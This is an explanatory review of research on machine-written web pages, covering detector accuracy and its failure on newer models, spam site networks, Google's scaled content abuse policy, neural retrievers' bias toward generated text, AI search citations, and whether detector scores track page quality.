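The web of 2014 may also be easier to classify than today's. An earlier version of the system described in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) made no mistakes on 120 test sites, but then flagged 16 of 1,315 sites (1.22%) that Common Crawl had visited only before ChatGPT's release. If the current version wrongly flagged human-written sites at that rate, roughly 15% of the sites it flagged in Common Crawl would be human-written; at a rate of 0.12%, about 1.5% would be.

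### A rise and a dip

He and Govindan ran DeGenTWeb on 117,069 sites from crawls between January 2020 and July 2026, and it flagged 7.3% of them as machine-dominated. They dated each site by the oldest page in its sample. The flagged share rose from 2.0% of sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for January to July 2026.

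In their introduction, the researchers describe steady growth from 2.0% to 20.9%, which leaves out the peak. The last period has only 2,839 sites, which they warn may make its figure less reliable. But the standard error for a sample that size is 0.8 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 4-point fall.

These shares come from an unusual group of sites. The researchers started with almost 1.3 million sites, and only 9% had 15 suitable pages in the archive. They did not classify sites in other languages or small sites, such as a plumber's site with five short pages. Language models make it easy to publish large amounts of prose, so machine-dominated sites may be more likely to have enough pages to qualify, and their share of all sites may well be lower.

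### How the detector went blind

Wix overhauled its website builder in September 2026. He and Govindan used it to make 67 new sites, and DeGenTWeb identified none of them as machine-written. The typical page scored 0.97, well inside the human range, compared with 0.86 for the 2025 Wix sites.

The researchers couldn't see what Wix had changed, so they also had nine language models from 2026 write seven sites each. DeGenTWeb missed every site by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, and about six in seven by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It still caught most or all of the sites by DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. Binoculars relies on two Falcon models from 2023, and text from the newest models is apparently about as improbable under the Falcon models as human writing is. The best of the other free detectors the researchers tried missed up to 43% of the new Wix sites.

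The system recognised all 67 when Pangram's commercial detector replaced Binoculars. Pangram also classified 660 pages from the new Wix sites and 660 pages from 2014 without a mistake, while even the best single Binoculars threshold would have misclassified 37.5% of them.

But Pangram cost about $100 for the small test, or 7.6 cents a page. At that price, checking 15 pages from each of 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, whereas Binoculars did the same amount of work for about $300 on a rented graphics processor. For this reason, He and Govindan kept Binoculars and treated their counts as minimums.

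A random sample of 2,000 sites, rather than 100,000, is enough to estimate the share of sites that are machine-dominated. Scoring the sample with Pangram would cost about $2,300. If the share were 20%, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the error from using a detector that misses the newest models.

If a detector can't recognise text from some models, the share of sites it flags can fall while the true share of machine-dominated sites rises. In a hypothetical example, 25% of new sites are machine-dominated and the detector recognises all of them. A year later the true share is 35%, but two-fifths of those sites come from models that the detector can't recognise, so it flags only 0.35 × 0.6, or 21%. The researchers suspect that something like this caused the dip in their own data. Open Pangram, whose training data came from newer models than Falcon, flagged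 a growing share of .com pages over the same months, which supports this explanation.

Testing on old human pages can't reveal this problem, so a team has to keep making new test sites with the tools publishers are using at the time. A few dozen sites every quarter would be enough to catch a failure this complete.

### Old addresses with new text

Many sites written mostly by machine use web addresses that existed long before ChatGPT. He and Govindan found 2,470 such sites in Bing search results, and the Internet Archive had saved pages from 1,669 of them before 2023.

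About a third of the 1,669 sites had been parked, unused or inactive. In 1997, CGS.org belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit, and it later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. HackySackGame.com was a placeholder in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. Gaps in the Archive's coverage can't explain most of these cases, since only about 6% of the other sites in the search results had a similar history.

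The remaining sites had been active and apparently switched to machine text. The researchers checked 883 of them, and Binoculars flagged 5.4% of their pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3% of later ones. On RAMIndustries.com, every car-maintenance guide from after ChatGPT's release began with a stray code marker of the kind chatbots put around web code. Sites that switched also seem to have published faster. In the median case, the Archive found new pages 2.3 times as fast as before, while the rate for other sites fell to 0.7 times its earlier level.

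The researchers also looked for switches in Common Crawl by comparing pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on each of 34,172 sites. On 14.0% of the sites, at least three-quarters of the later pages had lower scores than three-quarters of the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites met this test, so chance alone doesn't explain the shift. The shift doesn't always mean that a program took over the writing, since people may have used a chatbot to edit, and a redesign can change which text the software extracts. Sites that met the test did change their design more often than others.

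A domain's age is therefore a poor indicator of who writes its pages now, and a list of sites that were trustworthy in 2021 can't replace checking new pages.

### Who makes these sites, and why

The researchers had a language model sort 10,070 machine-dominated sites and 13,851 others by their main purpose. These are the shares by type:

| Type of site | Machine-dominated sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
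| Service businesses | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Publishers and blogs | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Online shops | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Sites paid for referring buyers | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Software sold by subscription | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal sites and organisations | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

The largest group of machine-dominated sites belongs to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers, heating engineers and clinics, and these sites usually include a form for booking an appointment. The businesses use machine text to attract customers, who may not care who wrote the page. Very few machine-dominated sites belong to individuals or organisations, perhaps because these owners benefit less from visitors and risk more harm to their reputation.

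Sites funded by advertising tend to earn from one-time visitors. Machine-dominated sites were more likely than others to use Google's AdSense, which is open to small publishers (16.9% against 12.1%), and less likely to use premium advertising networks. Requests for subscriptions or donations appeared on only 3.1% of machine-dominated sites, against 8.6% of others, and this gap was present in every category.

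Some owners run many such sites. Eighteen of the sites shared an AdSense account number, which identifies who gets paid. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one invented author with a generated portrait. Together, the 18 sites had more than 290,000 posts.

Another 32 sites looked identical and ran the same code, but carried no advertisements. They all linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links. Search engines treat a link as a sign that a page is worth reading, so a seller can make money from links on pages that nobody visits. Researchers who looked only for advertising would have missed the purpose of these sites.

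### How often they appear in Bing

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to guides from wikiHow and collected the top 20 results for each. At least one machine-dominated site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

These percentages make machine-dominated sites look more common than they are. The 2,470 sites appeared about six times each, for a total of about 15,000 appearances among up to 200,000 results. That is about 7.5% of results, or 1.5 in a typical top 20. This share is a minimum, because most sites in the results didn't have the 15 suitable pages needed for a verdict. Among sites with a verdict, 13.6% were machine-dominated.

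Bing ranked websites written mostly by machine almost as highly as other sites. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for other sites, and their average position was 11.7, compared with 11.2. But the study covers only sites that reached the top 20, so it can't show how many machine-written sites Bing had already pushed further down or removed.

### Why Google's results look more human

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* (2025) seems to contradict this. The agency collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and found that people had written 86% of the articles. It concluded that machine-generated content doesn't perform well in search.

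| | He and Govindan | Graphite |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Bing | Google |
| Queries | Titles of how-to guides | Search terms in ten categories, such as food, news and crypto |
| Unit | Sites with at least 15 suitable pages | Single articles and list articles |
| Detector | Binoculars | Surfer |
| Machine share | 13.6% | 14% |

Most of the contradiction comes from how the two studies report their results. The shares in the last row are nearly the same. If 14% of results were machine-generated and scattered at random, 78% of ten-result pages would contain at least one machine-generated result. Real results are less evenly spread, but a search engine can still return mostly human writing while showing at least one machine-generated article in a large share of searches.

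The two shares are close partly by luck. In Graphite's own tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. Correcting for this lowers the 14% to about 10%. The Bing figure would probably rise with a better detector, and it leaves out machine-written articles on mostly human sites because it classifies articles by site. Surfer found clearly machine-generated text in 4.5% of food articles and 14.1% of productivity articles, so a set of queries with fewer recipes would give a higher share.

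The two studies do differ on rank. Graphite found that 7% of articles in first place were machine-generated. The same correction lowers this to about 3%, so the gap between first place and the rest is larger than in the published figures. For each search term that had both human and machine-generated articles, Graphite also picked one of each at random, and the human article tended to rank higher.

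A real difference between Google and Bing could explain this. The choice of queries could also explain it, if established publishers compete harder for commercial search terms than for unusual practical questions. The unit of analysis probably contributes too, because He and Govindan took each site's median position over several queries. This pulls every site towards the middle of the list and could hide a shortage of machine text in first place.

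Graphite's earlier study, *AI Content & Search*, is weaker evidence on rank because it compared the best-placed human article for each search term with the best-placed machine-generated one. This method favors whichever group has more articles, even if authorship has no effect on Google's rankings. For example, if a list of 20 results has eight human articles and one machine-generated article in random order, the best human article will on average be in place 2.3 and the machine-generated one in place 10.5. The 2025 study avoids this error by using random pairs.

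Even a real difference in rank doesn't prove that Google penalises machine text. Older sites have had more time to collect links, and a larger share of their articles date from before ChatGPT. Age also affects the comparison with Graphite's finding that programs write about half of new articles, because search results contain articles of every age. By Graphite's figures, about a third of the articles published between ChatGPT's release and June 2025 were mostly machine-generated. If 40% of the articles in Google's results came from that period, 14% of all the articles in the results would be machine-generated even if Google applied no penalty.

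### What Google forbids

Google doesn't ban machine-generated text. Its spam policy forbids what it calls scaled content abuse, which Google defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The policy typically applies to large amounts of unoriginal content with little or no value, "no matter how it's created". Google gives these examples:

- generating many pages with AI tools without adding value for users
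- copying feeds, search results or other content and changing it with synonyms or automatic translation
- stitching together content from different pages without adding anything
- creating several sites to hide how much content there is
- publishing pages that contain search keywords but make little sense to a reader

Google's earlier rule was based on the tool used to write a page. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's John Mueller told website owners in April 2022 that text from machine learning software counted as automatically generated content and broke the guidelines. In February 2023, Google said that appropriate use of AI was allowed. Its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced the current rule, introduced that March along with one against buying expired domains to exploit their reputation. By then, light editing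 could disguise machine text, which made it hard to apply a rule based on how a page was written.

Whether a site written mostly by machine breaks the rule depends on its purpose and value, which no detector of machine text can measure. The 18 sites with 290,000 posts seem to fit several of the examples. The 32 sites with paid links would come under a separate rule against link spam, and generic posts at a former non-profit's address may count as expired domain abuse. A heating engineer with 15 accurate machine-written pages about boilers probably breaks no rule. Rijo notes that Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers action.

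### Evidence that Google enforces the rule

Google enforces its spam policies with an automated system, SpamBrain, and with human reviewers. SpamBrain lowers a site's rank without notice. Reviewers can also take what Google calls a manual action, in which case Google notifies the site's owner, who can ask for reconsideration. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

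Sites can lose their income from Google's ads if they violate its spam policies, because its rules for publishers forbid ads on such pages. AdSense, Google's advertising program for publishers, was nevertheless more common on sites written mostly by machine than on other sites. Either most of these sites follow the policies or Google hasn't acted against them, and the data can't show which.

In March 2024, Google director Elizabeth Tucker projected that the changes would cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. Outsiders cannot check this figure because Google alone decides what counts as low quality. Graphite's estimate of the share of articles that were mostly machine-generated was 12% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. These estimates show no decline, but they come from different detectors, and neither is from before the new rule.

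The remaining evidence is individual cases. In late 2023 the marketer Jake Ward boasted that he had copied the list of pages on a rival's site and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same subjects for Causal, a start-up. Traffic to Causal's site fell from about 610,000 visits at the start of October to 190,000 by the middle of December. This was before the current rule, so if Google caused the fall, it could evidently act against such sites without that rule.

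Google released at least three spam updates in 2026, in March, June and August. In *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, the consultant Gabe (2026) describes four anonymous sites that lost much of their ranking after the August update, which took two days. One had combined template pages with machine-generated text in a field where bad advice can harm people. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays similar reports. Gabe looked for sites that had dropped, and some owners had asked him for help, so his cases can't show how many machine-dominated sites kept their rank. Measuring enforcement would require listing machine-dominated sites before an update and comparing their ranks afterwards with those of similar human-written sites.

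Owners who clean up their sites may wait a long time for their search rankings to improve. *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery* (Southern, 2026) reports Mueller's statement that Google's systems may still judge a site by its old low-value pages, and Gabe says recovery takes months. According to its policy page, Google generally assumes that each page is about as good as the rest of its domain. This can hurt a site with a poor record, but it also helps explain why an old domain with a good record is worth buying.

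### Do neural search models favour machine text?

Ranking software could favour machine text even if nobody intended it to. Traditional keyword formulas such as BM25 score a page by the words it shares with the query. A neural retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how well the lists match. Several studies found that neural retrievers ranked passages rewritten by a language model above human originals with the same meaning. Keyword formulas vary in whether they favour human or machine text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

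*Perplexity Trap* (2025) offers one explanation, that neural retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, which machine text usually has. But the earlier studies tested only fully trained retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the same models at different stages of training. They mixed human passages with versions rewritten by Meta's language model Llama 2 and counted how often the right passage came first.

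Here are the results for the retriever Contriever on 7,830 questions. Most developers of neural retrievers train them on MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries with passages labelled as relevant.

| Stage of training | Human version came first | Machine version came first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on MS MARCO | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| After training on MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |

Before this training, other retrievers favoured human text on one set of questions and machine text on another. Afterwards all of them favoured machine text. The bias therefore comes from the training and isn't built into neural search.

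Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, explain how retrievers can come to favour machine text. Training raises the scores of passages that annotators marked as relevant and lowers the scores of others. In the MS MARCO dataset, the relevant passages are also more predictable on average and use slightly more specific words. A retriever can therefore improve its results by favouring such writing whatever the query. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways, so it benefits. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 tests on 14 collections, though not always by a significant margin.

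Perplexity accounts for only a small part of this bias. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in magnitude, or about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl also doubt that perplexity explains the bias. The retrievers must be responding to other features of fluent writing too. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing irrelevant training passages that resembled the relevant ones in style, and separately by removing the part of each passage's numerical representation that reflects this style.

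These experiments compare two versions of the same passage, but such versions rarely compete on the web. Google and Bing also use links and spam filters, and neither study of their results found an advantage for machine text. The bias is a more direct concern for small search tools that rank a company's documents or a chatbot's sources by neural scores alone.

Machine-generated text can also rank higher when it is written for search. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 queries. They then had a small GPT-5 model, instructed to write like a search marketing specialist, compile up to 20 articles per query from those pages, and added these to the pool. When the machine-generated articles made up 67% of the pool, they took 81% of the top ten places under BM25 and 80% under a ranker based on a language model.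 BM25 placed 40% of the added articles in the top ten, compared with 19% of the original pages.

An AI system that answered questions from these results was right 68% of the time, about as often as before, although the range of sources had shrunk. The researchers call this a deceptively healthy state. The added articles contained the correct answer more often than the original pages did (67% compared with 52%), so part of their success in the rankings was deserved. When articles were rewritten to contain false facts, the ranker based on a language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten, while BM25 gave them up to 24% of the places.

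### Sources that AI search tools cite

AI search tools write an answer and cite web pages for it, so a user may rely on a machine-generated page without opening it. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four such tools 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. The tools cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram classified 16% of these as machine-generated.

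| Tool | Share of cited sources classified as machine-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's share of machine-written sources is too low because sources without readable text were counted as human-written. If three-quarters of its sources were readable, as in the whole sample, its share would be about 10%, still far below Copilot's. In the paper's figures, health has a higher share than the environment (16.3% compared with 13.3%), although the introduction names the environment as the worst subject.

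The true shares may be higher. The researchers also tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, and it classified 31% as human-written. If all of those were errors, correcting for that miss rate would raise the overall share from 16% to about 23%. But GPTZero also classified 23 of those articles as human-written, about twice as many as expected if the two detectors made mistakes independently. Either both detectors miss some of the same machine-generated articles, or people wrote some of the articles on these sites.

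Graphite found a share of 18% for both ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2025, well above the figures in the table. It counted only articles and list articles, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos included government sites, Wikipedia and every other kind of page. Neither study measured how much machine text was available on the same questions, so neither can show whether the tools select it disproportionately.

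A machine-generated source isn't necessarily bad. Pangram flagged papers in a US government library of medical research, but the authors may have used a chatbot to improve their English. It also flagged 28 pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so in those cases one AI system was citing another.

Google's spam policy now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. But blocking the domains with the most machine-generated sources wouldn't remove much machine text from the citations, because the top 35 accounted for only a quarter of those sources. The 25 domains that the tools cited most often supplied nearly a quarter of all citations but only 2.9% of the machine-generated sources. The other machine-generated sources came from a very long list of domains that the tools cited only a few times each.

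## Whether a machine-like page is a poor page

Google's spam policy is about a page's value to readers, not who wrote it. In 2020, poor pages also tended to get high scores from detectors, so one lightweight program could roughly identify both machine text and poor pages.

### An early test at Google

In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and their colleagues at Google ran detectors on 500 million English pages from Common Crawl. They wanted to know whether a detector trained to tell GPT-2's output from human writing would also pick out badly written pages, without being given any examples labelled good or bad.

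One of their detectors was a classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. The other counted how many of a page's words fell in each of GLTR's four ranges, from GPT-2's top 10 predictions downwards. For comparison, the researchers trained a spam classifier on Enron emails, and it classified 96.9% of the test emails correctly.

For each detector, they took 35 pages from the lowest 0.5% of scores, 35 from the middle 0.5% and 35 from the highest 0.5%. Two people then rated the language of these 105 pages:

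- 0 if the text was incomprehensible or illogical
- 1 if it was comprehensible but poorly written
- 2 if it was comprehensible and reasonably well written

The researchers dropped any page that a rater found too hard to judge. They predicted a rating of 2 for the low-scoring pages, 1 for the middle group and 0 for the high-scoring ones, and correlated these predictions with the average of the two ratings.

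| Detector | Correlation with ratings | 95% interval | Spam classifier's correlation | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Word ranks | 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Bahri and colleagues also read pages from the top 0.01% of scores. They found text that someone had apparently translated out of English and back, companies selling essays to students, pages that strung search keywords together, and adult sites with long hidden passages of nonsense. In one low-quality page that they print, phrases about weight-loss tea repeatedly interrupt a story about a commander and two jars of sake. A neural language model probably wrote very little of this.

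The share of high-scoring pages jumped at the beginning of 2019. The researchers suggest that the technology for generating realistic text had matured by then, but OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model in November, so spammers would have had to adopt it almost at once to cause the jump. Machine translation or a few large spam sites could also explain it.

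### What the 0.74 leaves out

Sampling pages from the two ends of the score range makes a correlation look stronger than it would among randomly chosen pages, because it leaves out most of the cases that are hard to tell apart. If scores followed a bell curve and quality varied linearly with them, a correlation of 0.74 in a sample like this would correspond to about 0.42 among randomly chosen pages. Real scores don't follow a bell curve, so 0.42 is a rough estimate.

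The raters also saw only pages of at least 7,500 characters. High-scoring pages were most common at around 3,000 characters, so the raters never saw a typical suspicious page. The comparison put the spam classifier at a disadvantage too, because it was trained on emails and the researchers seem to have tested it on pages that each detector had picked from the extremes of its own scores.

Bahri and colleagues say plainly that they measured language quality and nothing else. A fluent page of false medical advice would get a 2.

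### Why fluent models weakened the link

GPT-2 often wrote nonsense, so a classifier that learned to recognise its output partly learned to recognise nonsense. Newer models removed much of the overlap between machine-written text and nonsense. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers mark the mistakes in about 1,300 news paragraphs written by people and four models. In one paragraph, GPT-3 wrote that Apple had hired Burberry's head of product design to bring a car's software and hardware together, which a worker might mark as a commonsense error.

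Incoherence and common-sense errors became rarer from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though human text still had the fewest. Grammar errors stopped declining. The method of choosing words mattered as much as the model. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable word, with a penalty for repetition, its paragraphs had as few marked errors as human ones. Without the penalty, it did worse than a large GPT-2 model.

Workers marked human paragraphs most often for jargon and for claims they would have had to look up. Dou and colleagues count these as problems for the reader, not as errors, and specific, informative writing may simply look this way to an outsider.

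Current detectors no longer flag the old kind of bad text. Dolezal and colleagues tested Pangram v3 on output from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two older OpenAI models that only continue a text and don't follow instructions, and it didn't detect it. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on old web pages, and it flagged hardly any. The old web had plenty of keyword pages and bad translations, so a detector that flags almost none of it can't be measuring writing quality.

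### When machine text scores as better

Some quality measures now rate machine-like pages higher than other pages. Developers of training sets often use a small classifier to score pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and drop those with low scores. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to change the presentation but keep the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter of this kind, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two other filters rose by more. Depending on the filter, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing a threshold of 3.

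A clear rewrite may deserve a somewhat higher score, since a page that is easier to follow teaches better. But part of the problem seems to be that the filters were trained on a language model's ratings. On 100 pages, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model applying the same criteria. The researchers drew these pages from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

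Most readers can't tell machine-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people recognised machine-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. With poems, people did slightly worse than guessing and rated the machine-written ones higher for rhythm and beauty. People who use language models for writing every day did much better on non-fiction.

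Many readers complain of "slop", a word for dull, low-quality machine text. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts to define it and had three professional copy-editors apply the definition to news articles and short answers, some of them written by people. The editors often highlighted the same passages, but they agreed on whether a whole text was slop only about as often as expected by chance (kappa between −0.12 and 0.11). Irrelevance, thin content and the wrong tone best predicted the label, which the editors also gave to some human-written articles.

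Bahri's raters could agree fairly well because incomprehensible text is easy to recognise. If editors can't agree on which fluent texts are poor, no detector can match all their verdicts. Language models didn't match them either. GPT-5 called 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about a third of them slop.

### Six tests on new websites

Dolezal and colleagues looked for a decline in quality across the web as a whole rather than in individual texts, using the new websites behind their 35% estimate. They took six common beliefs about what machine text does to the internet, found a measure for each, and calculated it for every month's sample of sites. They then correlated each measure's 33 monthly values with the machine share. They also asked US adults whether they agreed with each belief.

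| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are becoming more alike | Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Factual errors are more frequent | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
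| Pages link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Texts are longer and emptier | How far a compression program shrinks them | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Three-character strings that pages share | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no link. Only the first two are below the usual limit of 0.05, and both would also be below a stricter limit adjusted for six tests.

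For these two, the researchers also compared the pages directly. Machine pages had an average similarity of 0.070 to each other, against 0.053 for other pages. The machine figure is a third higher, but on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same meaning), both figures are so low that two random pages of either kind have almost nothing in common. The effect on the whole web is even smaller, because at a machine share of 35%, only about 12% of all pairs consist of two machine pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than human ones, the overall average rises by 4%, from 0.0526 to 0.0547.

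The difference in cheerfulness is much larger, with an average positive score of 0.70 for machine pages and 0.34 for the rest. The sentiment program was trained on tweets and scored only the first 500 characters of each page, where a business page usually makes its pitch. Sites written mostly by machine belong more often to businesses, as He and Govindan found. Pages advertising boiler repairs are cheerful and resemble each other, whoever writes them. Comparing machine and human pages within each type of site would show how much of either difference comes from the model.

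Machine text can make a collection more varied rather than more uniform. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) describes one such case. The articles by Llama and DeepSeek models contained fewer names and numbers than the human ones, which may matter more to a reader than how varied the collection is.

### What 33 monthly values can show

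The machine-generated share rose through most of the period, so a correlation with it is nearly the same as a correlation with the date. Anything else that drifted between 2022 and 2025, such as the mix of sites that the Internet Archive saved, could produce the same result. Correlating month-to-month changes would be a stricter but noisier test.

The four results without a significant link are weak evidence that no link exists. With 33 months of data, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant. The 95% interval for uniform style runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, so it includes 0.47, the correlation that was enough to confirm the belief about similar ideas.

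The test of factual errors is the weakest. GPT-4o-mini selected up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people each looked for evidence on the claims from five articles. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that this makes about 250 websites. That is fewer than eight a month, with at most 38 claims among them. If 5% of claims on human pages and 10% on machine pages were false, the monthly error rate would have risen from 5% to 6.75% by mid-2025, while random error in each month's figure would be about 3.5 points. The test would therefore usually miss the effect even if machine pages had twice the error rate of human ones. Pooling all the claims and comparing machine pages with human ones would make better use of the same fact-checking.

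The test also counted a claim as an error only if evidence contradicted it. Dolezal told the website 404 Media that machine text could still be adding claims that nobody can check.

Two of the other measures are poor proxies for what people worry about. Pages can share few three-character strings and still sound the same, and earlier studies of repeated phrases and grammar found that models resemble each other. The number of links on a page is also a poor guide to the quality of its sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with a language model. Grokipedia has many more citations per article, but the cited sites vary widely in quality, and Wikipedia's editors would reject some of them.

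### What the public believes

Most of the 853 adults surveyed agreed with all six beliefs, and the researchers stress how far these beliefs depart from their measurements. The two do differ on style, where agreement was highest and the data showed no clear effect. But the test for errors would miss a doubling in their number, so it can't show that people are wrong about errors.

The two halves of the study also ask different things. The statement about errors was that "I am encountering factually incorrect information and hallucinations more frequently". What people encounter depends on search engines and social media, whereas the sample consists of new websites that mostly have few visitors. Every statement also described a harm, and some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. (The published answers on factual errors add up to 110%, so at least one of those figures is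 wrong.)

Among people who took a side, 91.3% of those with an unfavourable view of AI's effect on society agreed with the statements, compared with 71.1% of the others. People who rarely used AI also agreed more often than regular users (88.3% compared with 76.2%).

### Flagged articles that people checked

Wikipedia offers better evidence on accuracy, because its articles must cite sources for their claims. Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students and other new editors to Wikipedia, ran the detector Pangram on all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources (Wiki Education, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, 2026).

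They expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the articles. More than two-thirds failed because they cited real, relevant-looking sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. A claim that its source doesn't support may still be true, so the fact-check by Dolezal and colleagues could easily have missed the fault.

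Wiki Education gives no failure rate for articles that Pangram didn't flag, and new editors also misread sources without using a chatbot. A flag doubles the risk of failure if a third of the unflagged articles also fail, but barely raises it if 60% do. The staff also knew that Pangram had flagged the articles they were reading. Still, a fault in nearly every cited sentence goes well beyond ordinary carelessness.

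An older study, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024), had similar results. The new articles its detectors flagged were typically of lower quality and often promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. But someone advertising a company on Wikipedia might have written an equally poor article by hand.

How a program produces text can matter as much as whether a program wrote it. *LLMpedia* (2026) presents an encyclopedia generated from the knowledge stored in a language model and compares it with Grokipedia, which follows Wikipedia's wording much more closely. When checked against Wikipedia, Grokipedia's share of true claims was 6.9 percentage points lower than LLMpedia's, and its share of false claims was more than twice as high. LLMpedia's creators ran this comparison themselves, so someone else needs to repeat it. Machine text can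 even improve on ordinary web pages. The search-optimised articles that Yu, Kim and Kim generated contained the right answer more often than the original pages did.

### Using a score to decide what to check

A high score from a current detector gives a spam fighter or corpus curator reason to look at a page more closely, but it doesn't establish that the page is bad. Wiki Education uses Pangram this way, according to its update *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Staff take flagged text out of live articles and ask the editor to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the editor can do that, the text may go back.

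Few web pages cite sources as Wikipedia does, so a spam team needs other checks, such as whether the site publishes hundreds of near-identical guides and whether it names a real author. The detector's flag is most useful when these checks take a lot of work, because it reduces the number of pages someone has to read.

Bahri's method may still work for its original purpose. A developer trains a language model on a collection of human text, has the model generate more, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Because the method needs only human text to start with, it is attractive in languages where nobody has labelled good and bad pages. If the aim is to find gibberish, the generator should be weak, because a classifier trained on a strong model's output would learn to recognise fluent prose instead.

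Teams should measure how well their score predicts quality on their own pages, whichever score they use. Reviewers could judge the quality of 200 pages, half of them flagged, without knowing which ones. Teams need to pair each flagged page with an unflagged page on a similar subject and from a similar type of site, so that they don't mistake a difference between kinds of site for a difference between human and machine writing.

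## What machine-generated text does to models trained on it

A clear, accurate page can still be poor training material, because a language model learns from the collection as a whole. The most discussed concern is model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of crawlable pages now contain text that a model wrote or edited. They expect the decline to depend on how much weight developers give that text in training. It also depends on whether the human text stays in the training set.

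### Fitting a curve to its own output

Even a program that learns only two numbers, a mean and a variance, can collapse when it is trained repeatedly on its own output. The program starts with 100 values drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1. It fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. It then draws 100 new values from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and repeats the process.

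The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample even when the whole sample lies a little to one side of the true centre, so the distances come out slightly too short. For n values,

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 values, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, to 90% of the original after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. Extreme values disappear first. In the original distribution, 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but only about 0.1% lie that far out once the variance has fallen to 37%. The mean also drifts, typically by 0.8 of an original standard deviation over 100 rounds, because nothing ties it to the original data.

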